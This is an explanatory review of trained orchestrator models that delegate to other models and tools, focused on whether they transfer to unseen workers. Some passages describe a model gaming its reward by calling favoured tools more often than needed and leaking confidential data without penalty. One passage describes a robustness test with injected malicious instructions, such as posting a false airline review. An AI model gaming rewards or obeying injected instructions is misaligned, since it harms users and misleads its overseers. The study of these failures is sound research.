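# Tool orchestration with unseen tools, and the safety of systems composed from several models

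## Orchestrators, tools and models used as tools

In tool orchestration, one language model solves a task largely by calling on other software. This model, the *orchestrator*, decides which tools and other models to call, in what order and with what instructions, and combines the results into an answer. It is often small. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator of eight billion parameters to direct far larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The main attraction of a small orchestrator is lower cost, since it can handle the easy steps itself and call a large model only where the task needs one. Researchers disagree about how well an orchestrator trained with one collection of tools and models works with another. This matters because such collections change every time a company releases or withdraws a model. A system that delegates to many models, sometimes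 from several companies, may also carry safety risks that none of the models carries alone, and it is unclear who can oversee the whole system and be held responsible for it.

A *tool* is anything the orchestrator can call through a defined interface, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a function that looks up a flight. A *worker* is a model or agent that the orchestrator calls to do part of the task; some papers call it a subagent, executor or expert. Workers count as tools because the orchestrator calls them in the same way. The tools and workers available for a task form the *pool*, and each has a *tool description*, a text describing what it does, what inputs it takes and sometimes what it costs. The *harness* is the ordinary software that surrounds all of these and carries messages, grants permissions and executes calls.

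### The loop

A user might ask an orchestrator how many days passed between the launch of Sputnik 1 and the first Moon landing. The orchestrator first reasons in writing that it needs two dates and then a subtraction. It then writes a call, a short block of structured text containing the name of the search tool and a query. The harness detects the block, runs the search and adds the result, 4 October 1957, to the text the orchestrator is working from. A second search gives 20 July 1969. The orchestrator then sends both dates to a coding model and instructs it to write a script that counts the days. The harness runs the script and returns the result, 4,307, to the orchestrator, which writes its answer.

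Every system discussed here repeats that cycle of reasoning, call and returned result. The full record of one attempt is a *trajectory*. Su and colleagues allow up to fifty turns per trajectory, while *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) allows at most four calls.

Su and colleagues' design lists every member of the pool in the same format, with a name, a description and a set of typed parameters. A call to GPT-5 therefore looks just like a call to a search engine, but models behave differently from other tools. A code interpreter normally returns the same output when given the same script twice, and it usually reports an error when it fails. Search is less repeatable because the web changes. A worker model takes instructions in ordinary language, its output depends on how the orchestrator words them, and it can return something fluent and wrong. It may also be stronger than the orchestrator.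 An eight-billion-parameter orchestrator has little reason to request a proof from GPT-5 unless it cannot produce one itself, so it cannot check the proof by redoing the work.

The orchestrator therefore depends heavily on the tool description. To describe a worker, Su and colleagues ran it on ten sampled training tasks and had another language model write a profile based on its successes and failures. The profile of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, lists mathematics and biology as strengths and chemical nomenclature and function-call parameters as sources of error, which is a lot of detail to infer from ten tasks.

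### History

This account starts in 2023 with *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a model to insert calls to five fixed tools into its own text: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator. The last two were themselves language models, but Toolformer could make only one call per input, could not feed one tool's output into another and did not consider how much computation a call required. A few weeks later, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as a controller that split a request into subtasks, picked a specialised model for each from its published description, and summarised the results. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) then fine-tuned a model to use web interfaces (APIs, which let one program call another) from their documentation, drawing on a collection of 16,464 real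 APIs. Reinforcement learning for orchestrators that call other models followed in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), by May 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot was reporting up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 model. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but neither company had disclosed whether it trains the coordination itself.

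### Routers, prompted orchestrators and trained orchestrators

A router is the simplest relative of an orchestrator. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a router's goal as choosing the most suitable model from a pool for a given query. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RouteWeaver*, write this as w = R(x), o = w(x), where the router R maps the query x to one worker w, whose output o is the result. The choice can be very crude, as in the software collection *LLMRouter* (2026), which includes a router that always picks the largest candidate and another that takes a vote among the models that did best on similar past queries. In either case, the router chooses only once, before any worker has produced a result.

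Wang and colleagues also define "multi-round" routing, where each choice of worker and sub-question depends on earlier outputs, and "agentic" routing, which adds roles and explicit dependencies between calls so that some calls can run in parallel. Both are orchestration as defined here, so Router-R1 is an orchestrator despite its name.

A prompted orchestrator is an off-the-shelf model given a list of tool descriptions and an instruction to use them well. HuggingGPT worked this way, and such a system is quick to set up. Su and colleagues tested how these models distribute their calls, using 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of PhD-level problems. They gave the orchestrator four workers to choose from and told it to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B, a small model, sent 73% of the work to GPT-5. GPT-5 in the same position chose itself or its smaller sibling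 GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. Preferring strong workers may be reasonable on very hard questions, but GPT-5's choices seem to have hurt its results. In the main experiments, it scored 21.2 on the benchmark with workers available and 35.1 with only search, code and similar basic tools. These results show that a model can be good at solving problems but bad at delegating them. They cover only two models and one prompt template, so they don't show that prompting always goes wrong, and newer models may well do better.

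A trained orchestrator runs the same loop, but its developers have adjusted its weights based on the outcomes of its trajectories. They usually don't train the workers. *E³-Orch* (2026), for example, updates only the orchestrator's parameters and treats the frozen workers as part of the environment. The orchestrator learns an *orchestration policy*, a rule for choosing the next call. Zhang's survey divides this policy into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the outputs and when to stop. None of the works in that survey explicitly trained the decision to stop.

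### The problem in symbols

Su and colleagues give a formal statement that fits most of the systems in later sections. A user supplies an instruction u. By step k the orchestrator has a history

hₖ = (u, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₖ₋₁, oₖ),

that is, the instruction followed by every action a it has taken and every observation o it has received. The policy πθ(aₖ | hₖ) gives the probability of each possible next action, where θ stands for the model's weights. An action is a call with its arguments; the observation oₖ₊₁ is whatever the environment returns. Each action has a price and takes time. At the end the whole trajectory τ earns a reward r(τ) between 0 and 1 for correctness. The aim is a high reward and close agreement with the user's preferences among tools, at low total cost and delay. Behind the observations lies a state that the orchestrator never receives directly, such as the full contents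 of a database.

Training needs these aims folded into one number, and the choice of formula matters. Zhang and colleagues use

R = R_format + (1 − α) · R_outcome + α · R_cost,

where α sets the weight on cost and badly formatted output scores −1 whatever else it achieves. In their main experiments α was zero, so those orchestrators had no incentive to economise. Wang and colleagues reward thrift only when the answer is correct, with an efficiency term 1 / (1 + C/C_ref), in which C is the trajectory's cost and C_ref a fixed reference cost. A correct trajectory at exactly the reference cost gets 0.5 for efficiency, and a cheap wrong answer gets nothing.

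Zhang and colleagues write the policy as π(y | x; P), the probability of an output y for a question x given a pool P. In practice, the policy receives P as text descriptions in the prompt. *Transfer* is how well the policy still performs when θ is kept fixed and P is replaced with a different pool P′.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of the trained orchestrators discussed later learned by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each training task the current policy produces a group of several trajectories. A scoring rule or a reward model gives each one a reward R(τ), and the algorithm converts the rewards into *advantages*:

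A(τ) = (R(τ) − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Training then makes choices more probable if they come from trajectories with a positive advantage and less probable if they come from trajectories with a negative one, with a cap on how far a single update can move the policy. Suppose an orchestrator attempts a task eight times and succeeds once, earning a reward of 1 for the success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight attempts had succeeded, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the orchestrator would learn nothing from them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that Router-R1 uses by default, trains a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses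 the group's average reward as the baseline instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the signal from tasks on which nearly every attempt had the same outcome, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that some researchers want to drop the division for that reason. Dropping it would put less weight on hard tasks with a rare success, which may be the most instructive ones. In the example above, the lone success would count for 0.875 instead of 2.65.

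For orchestration, a more important property of standard GRPO is that it gives every choice in a trajectory the same advantage. If an orchestrator makes a pointless call to an expensive worker and still reaches the right answer, training can reinforce that call too. Wang and colleagues partly address this by computing separate advantages for the choice of execution mode and for the steps within that mode. Their system, like Router-R1, excludes the workers' text from the update, so the orchestrator learns from its own choices and not to imitate its workers. Training can also end in *routing collapse*, where the orchestrator sends almost every call to one worker.

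### Six things "unseen" can mean

Papers on orchestration often report that a policy generalises to unseen tools. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) usefully separates tests on new tasks, new tools and new environments, but "new tools" still covers at least six different changes to the tool pool.

1. The same function under a new name or schema. The evaluation in *AdaReasoner* (2026), a system for visual reasoning, swapped every tool definition for a different one and kept the underlying functions. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, went as far as random names such as Tool_2A3D, which leave only the description to go by.
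2. A new subset of a known pool. The orchestrator has met every tool in training, though not in this combination.
3. A new worker in a familiar role, as when one coding model replaces another.
4. A larger pool. Past a certain size the descriptions no longer fit in the prompt and something has to preselect. Shen and colleagues filtered models by task type and ranked them by downloads; Qin and colleagues trained a separate retriever. A test of this kind measures the preselection as much as the orchestrator.
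5. New prices for the same tools. An orchestrator that ignores prices can keep its accuracy here and still do badly on cost.
6. A tool with a new function. The orchestrator has to work out from text alone that a step no training tool could perform is now possible.

These do not get steadily harder. In an early grading of novelty by Qin and colleagues, their model passed 57% of new single-tool requests for known tools, 61% for new tools from a known category and 62% for tools from a category absent from training. But the researchers had given the model the right interfaces for each request, so the test measured how well it read documentation and is only weak evidence of how well it would choose tools from a pool.

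When a model must choose which tools to use, even renaming them can reduce its performance. Lv and colleagues trained two versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, one on recorded demonstrations and one with GRPO. When random identifiers replaced the tool names, the model trained on demonstrations made many more invalid calls and lost much of its accuracy. The GRPO model's performance also declined, but less. Changing a keyword in the call format harmed neither model's performance. Reversing the order in which two familiar tools had to run greatly reduced both models' performance, even though the documentation stated the new order.

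The starkest failure is in *WeaveAgent* (2026), an agent that picks tools for analysing satellite images. Its catalogue included a detector for oriented objects that was absent from training, and 62 test queries required it. None of the three trained versions ever chose it, and one sent 48 of the queries to the detector it had been trained with. The paper concludes that a policy needs exposure to a tool in training, not just a catalogue entry, to generalise to it. That conclusion is probably too broad, because training involved only two tools, and a policy can choose between two tools without learning to consult a catalogue.

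These results reflect two sources of information an orchestrator has about its workers, their descriptions and its own training. Zhang and colleagues call the description an initial prior, which the policy refines in training as it discovers what each worker is good at. They also hold that a new model can be added to the pool through its description, without retraining. Both claims can be true, but what the policy learns in training is stored in its weights and concerns particular workers, so it has only the description of a new model to go on. A policy that relies more on experience with its old pool should therefore be expected to lose more of its performance with a new one.

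## The case for transfer: ToolOrchestra's training and its test on unseen models

Su and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, think varied training can teach an orchestrator to rely more on tool descriptions than on its experience of particular workers. They published their method, ToolOrchestra, in November 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It changes the available tools and their prices from one training task to the next. They tested their trained model, Orchestrator-8B, with a pool of workers that were nearly all new to it, and it outscored every prompted model they tried in the same role. They conclude that it adapts by understanding the new workers' skills and weaknesses from their descriptions. The scores are fairly good evidence that it adapts, but much weaker evidence that it does so by reading descriptions.

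### The case against prompting

NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, a guide for developers, argues that writing a good prompt for an existing model isn't enough, even though it would be cheaper than training a new one. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that are correct, cheap and quick, while prompting alone gives it no such feedback.

The main evidence is Su and colleagues' pilot study on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), in which prompted models delegated in lopsided ways. GPT-5 sent about twice as many calls to GPT-5-mini (66%) as to another copy of itself (32%), and Qwen3-8B relied mainly on GPT-5. After training, the same Qwen3-8B, now Orchestrator-8B, sent 33% of its calls to GPT-5, 33% to GPT-5-mini, 27% to Qwen3-32B and 6% to a coding model. Su and colleagues describe GPT-5's pattern as "self-enhancement bias", a preference for one's own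 relatives, and Qwen3-8B's as a habit of choosing the strongest tool whatever the cost. (Their appendix attaches the labels the other way round.)

GPT-5's choices from a different pool of models cast doubt on the self-preference explanation. In a revised version of the paper, Su and colleagues report which workers GPT-5 chose when GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were unavailable. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were available but together received only 6% of the calls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 received 66%, and a model listed as Claude Sonnet 4.1 received 25%. GPT-5 may instead have chosen GPT-5-mini in the pilot because the prompt asked for the best results at the lowest cost, and GPT-5-mini is cheap and fairly strong.

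Prompting also worked better for some models than the pilot suggests. With workers available, Claude Opus 4.1's HLE score rose from 19.8 to 34.6, and the open model Qwen3-235B's rose from 14.0 to 32.8. Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1, a modest advantage over the best prompted orchestrator. Its cost advantage was much larger, at an average of 9.2 US cents per task against 52.5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 29.7 for Qwen3-235B.

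### Training with changing tools and prices

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 GPUs, sampling eight trajectories per task. Their full catalogue contained thirteen worker models in four roles: writing search queries, writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering general questions. It also included web search, search over a local document index and a Python interpreter.

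For each training task, ToolOrchestra made only a random subset of this catalogue available. It also varied the prices from task to task, using the rates of ten companies that host models. An orchestrator that had learned to send every hard step to GPT-5 would often find it unavailable and have to choose among the options described in the prompt.

That should discourage dependence on any single worker, but it doesn't force the model to read the workers' descriptions. An orchestrator could earn similar rewards in training by learning roughly how good each of the thirteen workers is and calling the best one available. An eight-billion-parameter model can easily store that much. The two strategies would give different results only when a worker outside the catalogue appeared.

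The training tasks came from GeneralThought-430K, a public collection of reasoning problems, and ToolScale, a synthetic dataset that Su and colleagues built because few existing tool-use tasks had answers that a program could check. They chose ten domains, such as restaurants, railways and medicine. For each domain, a language model generated a database and functions to read or change it. The model then listed things a user might want and turned each into a specific task with a reference list of correct function calls. Another model made the tasks harder by adding constraints.

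In one restaurant task, a customer named Jasper wants to repeat last Monday's dinner booking on the following Wednesday. The agent must find out what Jasper ordered and for how many people, check that a suitable table is free and that a chef is on duty for every dish, then make the booking, charge the same payment method and credit Jasper's membership card. The reference solution has twelve stages.

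Su and colleagues discarded a task if its reference calls produced an error, if it needed no calls, or if language models failed it in all eight attempts. An attempt at one of the remaining tasks counts as correct only if it leaves the database in the same state as the reference calls would, operates on the same entries, and gives the user any information the task requires.

ToolScale's ten domains contain 197 functions and 4,063 tasks. NVIDIA reports using only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts for the training run, so Orchestrator-8B may have been trained on only part of the dataset. If so, the method needs surprisingly little data.

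Su and colleagues kept the training stable by leaving out groups of attempts with nearly identical rewards, attempts with badly formatted calls, and attempts that produced no valid answer. When they included attempts with no valid answer, the average reward began to fall after about 400 training steps.

### The reward

The reward combines correctness, cost, speed and the user's preferences among tools. For each trajectory τ, Su and colleagues record a list of quantities M. It contains the number of calls to each tool, a 1 or 0 for correctness, the cost in money and the time taken. They write cost and time as negative numbers, so that a cheaper or faster attempt has a higher value. They then rescale each quantity across all the attempts at the same task, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

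M̂ₖ(τ) = (Mₖ(τ) − min Mₖ) / (max Mₖ − min Mₖ).

If a quantity is the same in every attempt, they set it to zero. A second list, P, holds the user's weight for each quantity, from 0 to 1. The reward is

R(τ) = M̂(τ) · P if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

The dot means multiplying each rescaled quantity by its weight and adding the results. For questions with a short factual answer, GPT-5 judges whether the answer is correct.

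Suppose an orchestrator attempts a task three times, and the user gives correctness and cost a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.

| Attempt | Answer | Cost (cents) | Correctness, rescaled | Cost, rescaled | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| B | correct | 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1.15 |
| C | wrong | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |

Attempt A costs the most, so it gets 0 for cost. Attempt B gets (−10 + 30) / (−2 + 30), or about 0.71. Attempt C is the cheapest, but it gets a total reward of 0 because its answer is wrong. Without that rule, C would have scored 1, the same as A, and the orchestrator would have learned to treat a cheap wrong answer as equal to an expensive correct one. The mean reward is about 0.90 and the standard deviation about 0.70, and GRPO uses these to calculate the advantages in the last column. Training makes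 B much more likely, A slightly more likely and C less likely.

If the reward measured only correctness, a group in which every attempt succeeds would give GRPO no training signal. ToolOrchestra's reward also includes cost, so such a group can still provide one. In a group of only A and B, the correctness term would drop out, A would score 0 and B would score 1. Their advantages would be −1 and 1, so training would make A less likely even though its answer was correct. This pressure probably explains much of Orchestrator-8B's low cost.

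One drawback of the weights for individual tools is that they can't be negative, so a call to a tool the user wants to avoid carries no penalty. In one example in the appendix, an employee has confidential data on a company server and wants to avoid outside services as far as possible. The weights are 1 for local search and for two open models that the company could host itself, and 0 for web search and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini. Two correct attempts with the same number of local calls would earn the same reward, even if one had also sent the confidential data to OpenAI. The reward also counts calls, so an orchestrator can raise its score by calling a favoured tool more often than it needs to.

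The reward has no term for safety. An orchestrator loses no reward for leaking data to a worker or passing on a harmful instruction, provided the final answer is correct. ToolScale's database check is a partial exception, since an attempt fails if it changes the database in a way the task didn't call for.

Su and colleagues tested one kind of misuse after training. They added malicious instructions to 278 tasks, such as telling the agent to leave a positive airline review that didn't reflect the user's experience. Orchestrator-8B resisted in 65.4% of cases, compared with 58.7% for GPT-5, 52.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 47.6% for Qwen3-235B, but about a third of the attacks on it still succeeded. The database check may have helped by training the model not to make stray changes, though they didn't investigate why it resisted more often. NVIDIA has released the model's weights for research and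 development only.

### Results with familiar workers

Su and colleagues evaluated Orchestrator-8B on the text-only questions in HLE, on FRAMES and on τ²-Bench. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require information from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, an agent helps users with telecom, retail and airline problems by talking to them and calling functions. The table compares Orchestrator-8B with its untrained base model and with the strongest worker in each pool acting alone. "Basic tools" means search, a code interpreter and the functions that belong to a benchmark.

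| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B, familiar pool | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, familiar pool | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 alone, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B, new pool | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, new pool | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 alone, basic tools | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 |

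With familiar workers, Orchestrator-8B scored two to three points higher than GPT-5 alone on each benchmark (37.1 against 35.1 on HLE, for example), at less than a third of the cost. The saving is more convincing than the lead in accuracy. FRAMES has 824 questions, so a score near 75 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and chance could explain the difference. On τ²-Bench, OpenAI had reported 84.2 for GPT-5, higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7.

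Most of the accuracy came from the workers rather than training. With only basic tools, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 on HLE. Giving it the workers raised that to 30.6, and training added another 6.5 points. Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds. Still, training does seem to improve accuracy, since a trained 1.7-billion-parameter orchestrator outscored the untrained 8-billion-parameter model on all three benchmarks.

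The τ²-Bench score already reflects some transfer. ToolScale has no telecom domain, and a different research team wrote the functions in τ²-Bench, so most of them were probably new to Orchestrator-8B. But Qwen3-8B without ToolOrchestra's training reached 72.3 with the same functions and workers, which means much of that ability predates the training.

### Results with new workers

For the transfer test, Su and colleagues replaced the whole set of worker models. The new pool contained Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.1, GPT-4o, o3-mini, the coding model Codestral-22B, two mathematics models and Google's Gemma-3-27b-it. All but Gemma-3-27b-it are absent from the list of training tools. Gemma is listed there for writing search queries, but in the test it answered general questions.

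The roles, web search, local search and the code interpreter all stayed the same. The test therefore measures how well Orchestrator-8B uses new workers in familiar roles. It doesn't show whether the model could use a tool whose function no training tool had.

With the new pool, Orchestrator-8B's scores fell by 15.1 points on HLE, 2.5 on FRAMES and 31.4 on τ²-Bench. These losses do not by themselves show that its policy depended on the old workers, because the new pool also lacked GPT-5, and even a perfect orchestrator would do worse with weaker workers. In their appendix, Su and colleagues attribute the fall to the better tools in the old pool. They point out that two prompted orchestrators, which had no training to transfer, also lost points on HLE, 18.1 for Qwen3-235B and 16.8 for Claude Opus 4.1.

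A comparison between the strongest workers supports their explanation. With only basic tools, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 15.3 points lower than GPT-5 on HLE, 10.5 lower on FRAMES and 31.7 lower on τ²-Bench. The gaps on HLE and τ²-Bench almost exactly match Orchestrator-8B's losses. So in both pools, Orchestrator-8B performed slightly better than the best available worker alone, except on FRAMES with the new pool, where it scored ten points higher.

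This still doesn't show how much performance Orchestrator-8B lost through imperfect transfer. To measure that, researchers would need to train a second orchestrator on the new pool and test it there, which Su and colleagues didn't do. If the second orchestrator also scored about 22 on HLE, Orchestrator-8B transferred almost perfectly. If it scored 30, the weaker workers would explain only about half of the fall. Researchers could also test Orchestrator-8B on a new pool with a worker as strong as GPT-5, which would remove most of the difference in worker quality.

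The comparison with the untrained model is more favourable to transfer. In the familiar pool, Orchestrator-8B led Qwen3-8B by 6.5 points on HLE, 7.4 on FRAMES and 7.9 on τ²-Bench. In the new pool, which lacked GPT-5, its lead grew to 9.4, 38.9 and 10.5. The lead should have mostly disappeared if training had only taught Orchestrator-8B when to call GPT-5. Qwen3-8B was more affected by the change. It had averaged six GPT-5 calls per task in the familiar pool, half of all its calls, and its FRAMES score fell from 68.9 to 34.9 without GPT-5.

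But Orchestrator-8B may have learned other skills in training, such as how to search well, how to write a valid call and when to stop. These skills would carry over to any pool with the same basic tools, whether or not it read the descriptions of the new workers. FRAMES largely tests finding information, and local search was the tool Orchestrator-8B called most often in the familiar pool. Better searching could therefore explain both the small fall on FRAMES and the very large lead over Qwen3-8B. Running Orchestrator-8B with basic tools and no workers would show how much of its advantage comes from these skills, but the paper doesn't include that test.

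Orchestrator-8B's savings transferred less well than its accuracy. It cost 67% less than untrained Qwen3-8B in the familiar pool, but only 8% less in the new pool. It remained cheaper than the larger prompted orchestrators, which cost 54 to 102 cents with the new workers. Some increase in cost was unavoidable because Claude Opus 4.1 is expensive. But the new pool would be a poor choice for anyone who still had access to GPT-5. GPT-5 alone cost slightly less than Orchestrator-8B with the new workers, matched it on FRAMES and scored far higher on the other two benchmarks.

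### Whether it reads the descriptions

Su and colleagues say their results confirm that varied training improves generalisation. Their experiments can't establish this, because they didn't train a comparison model on a fixed pool of tools. Such a model might have transferred just as well. It would be simple to train two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same tasks, one with changing tools and prices and the other without, and test both with new workers.

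There is also no direct evidence that Orchestrator-8B used the new descriptions. The paper breaks down Orchestrator-8B's calls in detail for the familiar pool, but for the new pool it breaks down only GPT-5's calls. Orchestrator-8B may have matched each step to a worker with the right strengths, or it may have sent nearly everything to Claude Opus 4.1. Either could produce a score slightly above that of Claude Opus 4.1 alone.

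The clearest test would be to swap the models' descriptions, so that a weak mathematics model had Claude Opus 4.1's description and vice versa. An orchestrator that relies on descriptions would choose badly, and its score would drop sharply. If its score barely changed, its choices must depend on something else.

The descriptions were also unusually helpful. Su and colleagues produced them for the new workers in the same way as for the old ones, from each worker's results on ten training tasks, so their style was familiar to Orchestrator-8B. A company that adds a newly released model to its pool could do the same, at some expense, but many would probably just copy the developer's description. The paper does not show how well Orchestrator-8B performs when descriptions are vague or flattering.

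### New prices and instructions

In a separate test, Su and colleagues kept the familiar workers but used prices from DeepInfra, a hosting company whose rates were not used in training. Orchestrator-8B scored 36.9 on HLE, 76.6 on FRAMES and 80.4 on τ²-Bench, all within 0.3 points of its earlier results. Its average cost fell about 18%, from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. None of the prompted orchestrators saved more than about 9%.

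ToolOrchestra interprets this as evidence that the model adapts to unfamiliar prices. It may, but its costs could also have fallen without any change in behaviour. Orchestrator-8B made relatively little use of GPT-5, so cheaper open models would have lowered its costs more than those of orchestrators that spent most of their money on GPT-5. The paper doesn't report whether Orchestrator-8B's calls changed. Prices at one more commercial host may also be close to those at the ten companies used in training. A harder test would make GPT-5 cheaper than a small open model and check whether Orchestrator-8B switched to GPT-5.

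Orchestrator-8B responds to written instructions about cost. When told to get the best performance at any price, it scored 39.2 on HLE at 25.7 cents per task. When told to work within a limited budget, it scored 30.6 at 4.6 cents, while untrained Qwen3-8B cost 27.6 cents for the same 30.6. Because the model can adjust its policy to text in its prompt, it is more plausible that it also uses tool descriptions. But this experiment used familiar workers, whose abilities the model could have learned in training.

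Su and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't trained an orchestrator larger than eight billion parameters or tested the method on code generation or web interaction. Their transfer test used only one new pool. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) offers an outside comparison. It includes ToolOrchestra as one of the baselines in a test on three replacement models, but the paper's own orchestrator had a higher average score than ToolOrchestra.

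## Other trained orchestrators and what was new in their tests

Five other trained orchestrators are said to generalise, but they were tested on different kinds of change. In one case, only the tasks were new. In the others, researchers removed, replaced or added workers, or rewrote the tool definitions. Only one experiment gave a model a tool whose function no training tool had, and the new tool improved results on one kind of problem and worsened them on another. Together, the tests add to ToolOrchestra's evidence that orchestrators can transfer to new workers in familiar roles. One paper also compares training on varied tool definitions with training on fixed ones, which is a version of the comparison that Su and colleagues left out.

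### New tasks for familiar workers

The Japanese company Sakana AI has developed two orchestrators for the same pool of seven workers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open models (counting Qwen3-32B twice, with and without extended reasoning). *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds the smaller one around a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It discards the text this model writes and uses only its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the conversation inside the model. A single added layer of about 10,000 parameters turns that list into ten scores, one for each worker and one for each of three roles.

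At each turn, TRINITY calls the model with the highest score and gives it the role with the highest score. A "thinker" plans or criticises, a "worker" carries out a concrete step, and a "verifier" either accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. (All seven models are workers in the broader sense used so far, but TRINITY uses the word for only one role.) The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer, or after five turns.

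Xu and colleagues trained this layer, and a few thousand parameters inside the small model, with an evolutionary algorithm called sep-CMA-ES. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, and any single parameter affects it very little, so the signal that ordinary reinforcement learning needs gets lost in noise. In each generation, sep-CMA-ES makes about 32 randomly altered copies of the current parameters and runs each copy 16 times, which takes about 500 complete attempts. It then averages the copies, giving more weight to the successful ones, to produce the next version.

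Sakana AI trained TRINITY on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming, then tested it on four others: AIME 2025, BigCodeBench, MT-Bench and GPQA Diamond. According to a company summary, TRINITY scored higher on average across the new benchmarks than any of its seven workers. The company calls this zero-shot transfer, and TRINITY clearly did more than memorise its training questions. But three of the four new benchmarks cover competition mathematics, programming and science, which are close to what it had trained on, and the workers were the same as in training.

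TRINITY doesn't read tool descriptions, so it couldn't have been tested with new workers described in text. Its output layer has one slot per worker. An eighth model would need an eighth slot, whose weights training would not have set. If someone put a new model into an existing slot, TRINITY would choose it whenever it would have chosen the old one. A system can therefore succeed on new tasks without being able to use a new worker sensibly.

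### New subsets of a known pool

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained Sakana AI's larger orchestrator, a seven-billion-parameter model called the Conductor. Before any worker starts, the Conductor writes the whole workflow as three lists of equal length: the worker for each step, the instruction for each step, and an access list that determines which earlier results each worker can see.

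In one programming example, the Conductor has Model 2 devise an algorithm, then gives that answer to Model 0 to implement. It can also give two workers empty access lists, so that they work independently, and have a third compare their answers. A workflow has at most five steps. The basic Conductor can't change its plan in response to a result, but Nielsen and colleagues also trained a variant that can read the final output and write a second workflow.

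The Conductor was trained with GRPO on 960 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem in a training step. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer from a readable workflow 0.5, and an unreadable workflow 0. With the full pool, the Conductor averaged 77.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5 alone. On the three benchmarks that were new to it, it beat the best single worker by 2.5 points on AIME 2025, 0.4 on BigCodeBench and 2.7 on GPQA Diamond. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so 2.5 points is less than one question.

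Nielsen and colleagues also say that the Conductor adapts to "arbitrary sets of open- and closed-source agents". They fine-tuned it with a random subset of the seven workers available for each question, then tested it with only the proprietary models and with only the open ones. It performed as well as before with the proprietary models. With the open models, which it had rarely used until then, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% when all the models had tight limits on output length.

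This shows that a policy can learn to do without the workers it selects most often. But both subsets came from the original seven workers, so "arbitrary" here means any selection from the pool the Conductor was trained with. Nielsen and colleagues report no test with a worker from outside that pool. There are only 35 ways to choose three workers from seven and 35 ways to choose four, so the fine-tuning may even have included the two combinations in the test.

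The Conductor would have difficulty using a newly added worker, because its prompt identifies workers only as "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on. Nielsen and colleagues chose these labels so that it would try every worker without bias from familiar names. The Conductor therefore has to learn each worker's strengths through rewards in training, and it would have no information about what a new "Model 7" does well.

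One of their experiments suggests how much this knowledge helps. They put GPT-5 in the Conductor's place, with the same prompt and all seven workers, and it scored 50.9 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.9 for the trained Conductor. With only the three strongest workers, GPT-5 scored 67.4. Nielsen and colleagues blame the low scores on GPT-5's mistaken beliefs about particular models, which is hard to reconcile with anonymous labels. If GPT-5 saw only numbers, it could not tell which worker was which, and a Conductor with seven new workers would have the same problem.

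Some of the Conductor's skill should still carry over. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that told every worker only to solve the user's question. It scored 58.6 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 64.3 with tailored instructions under the same output limits. On three other benchmarks, the difference was less than a point. Clear instructions for a programming problem would probably help any competent coding model, including an unfamiliar one.

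### A replaced pool and the case for majority voting

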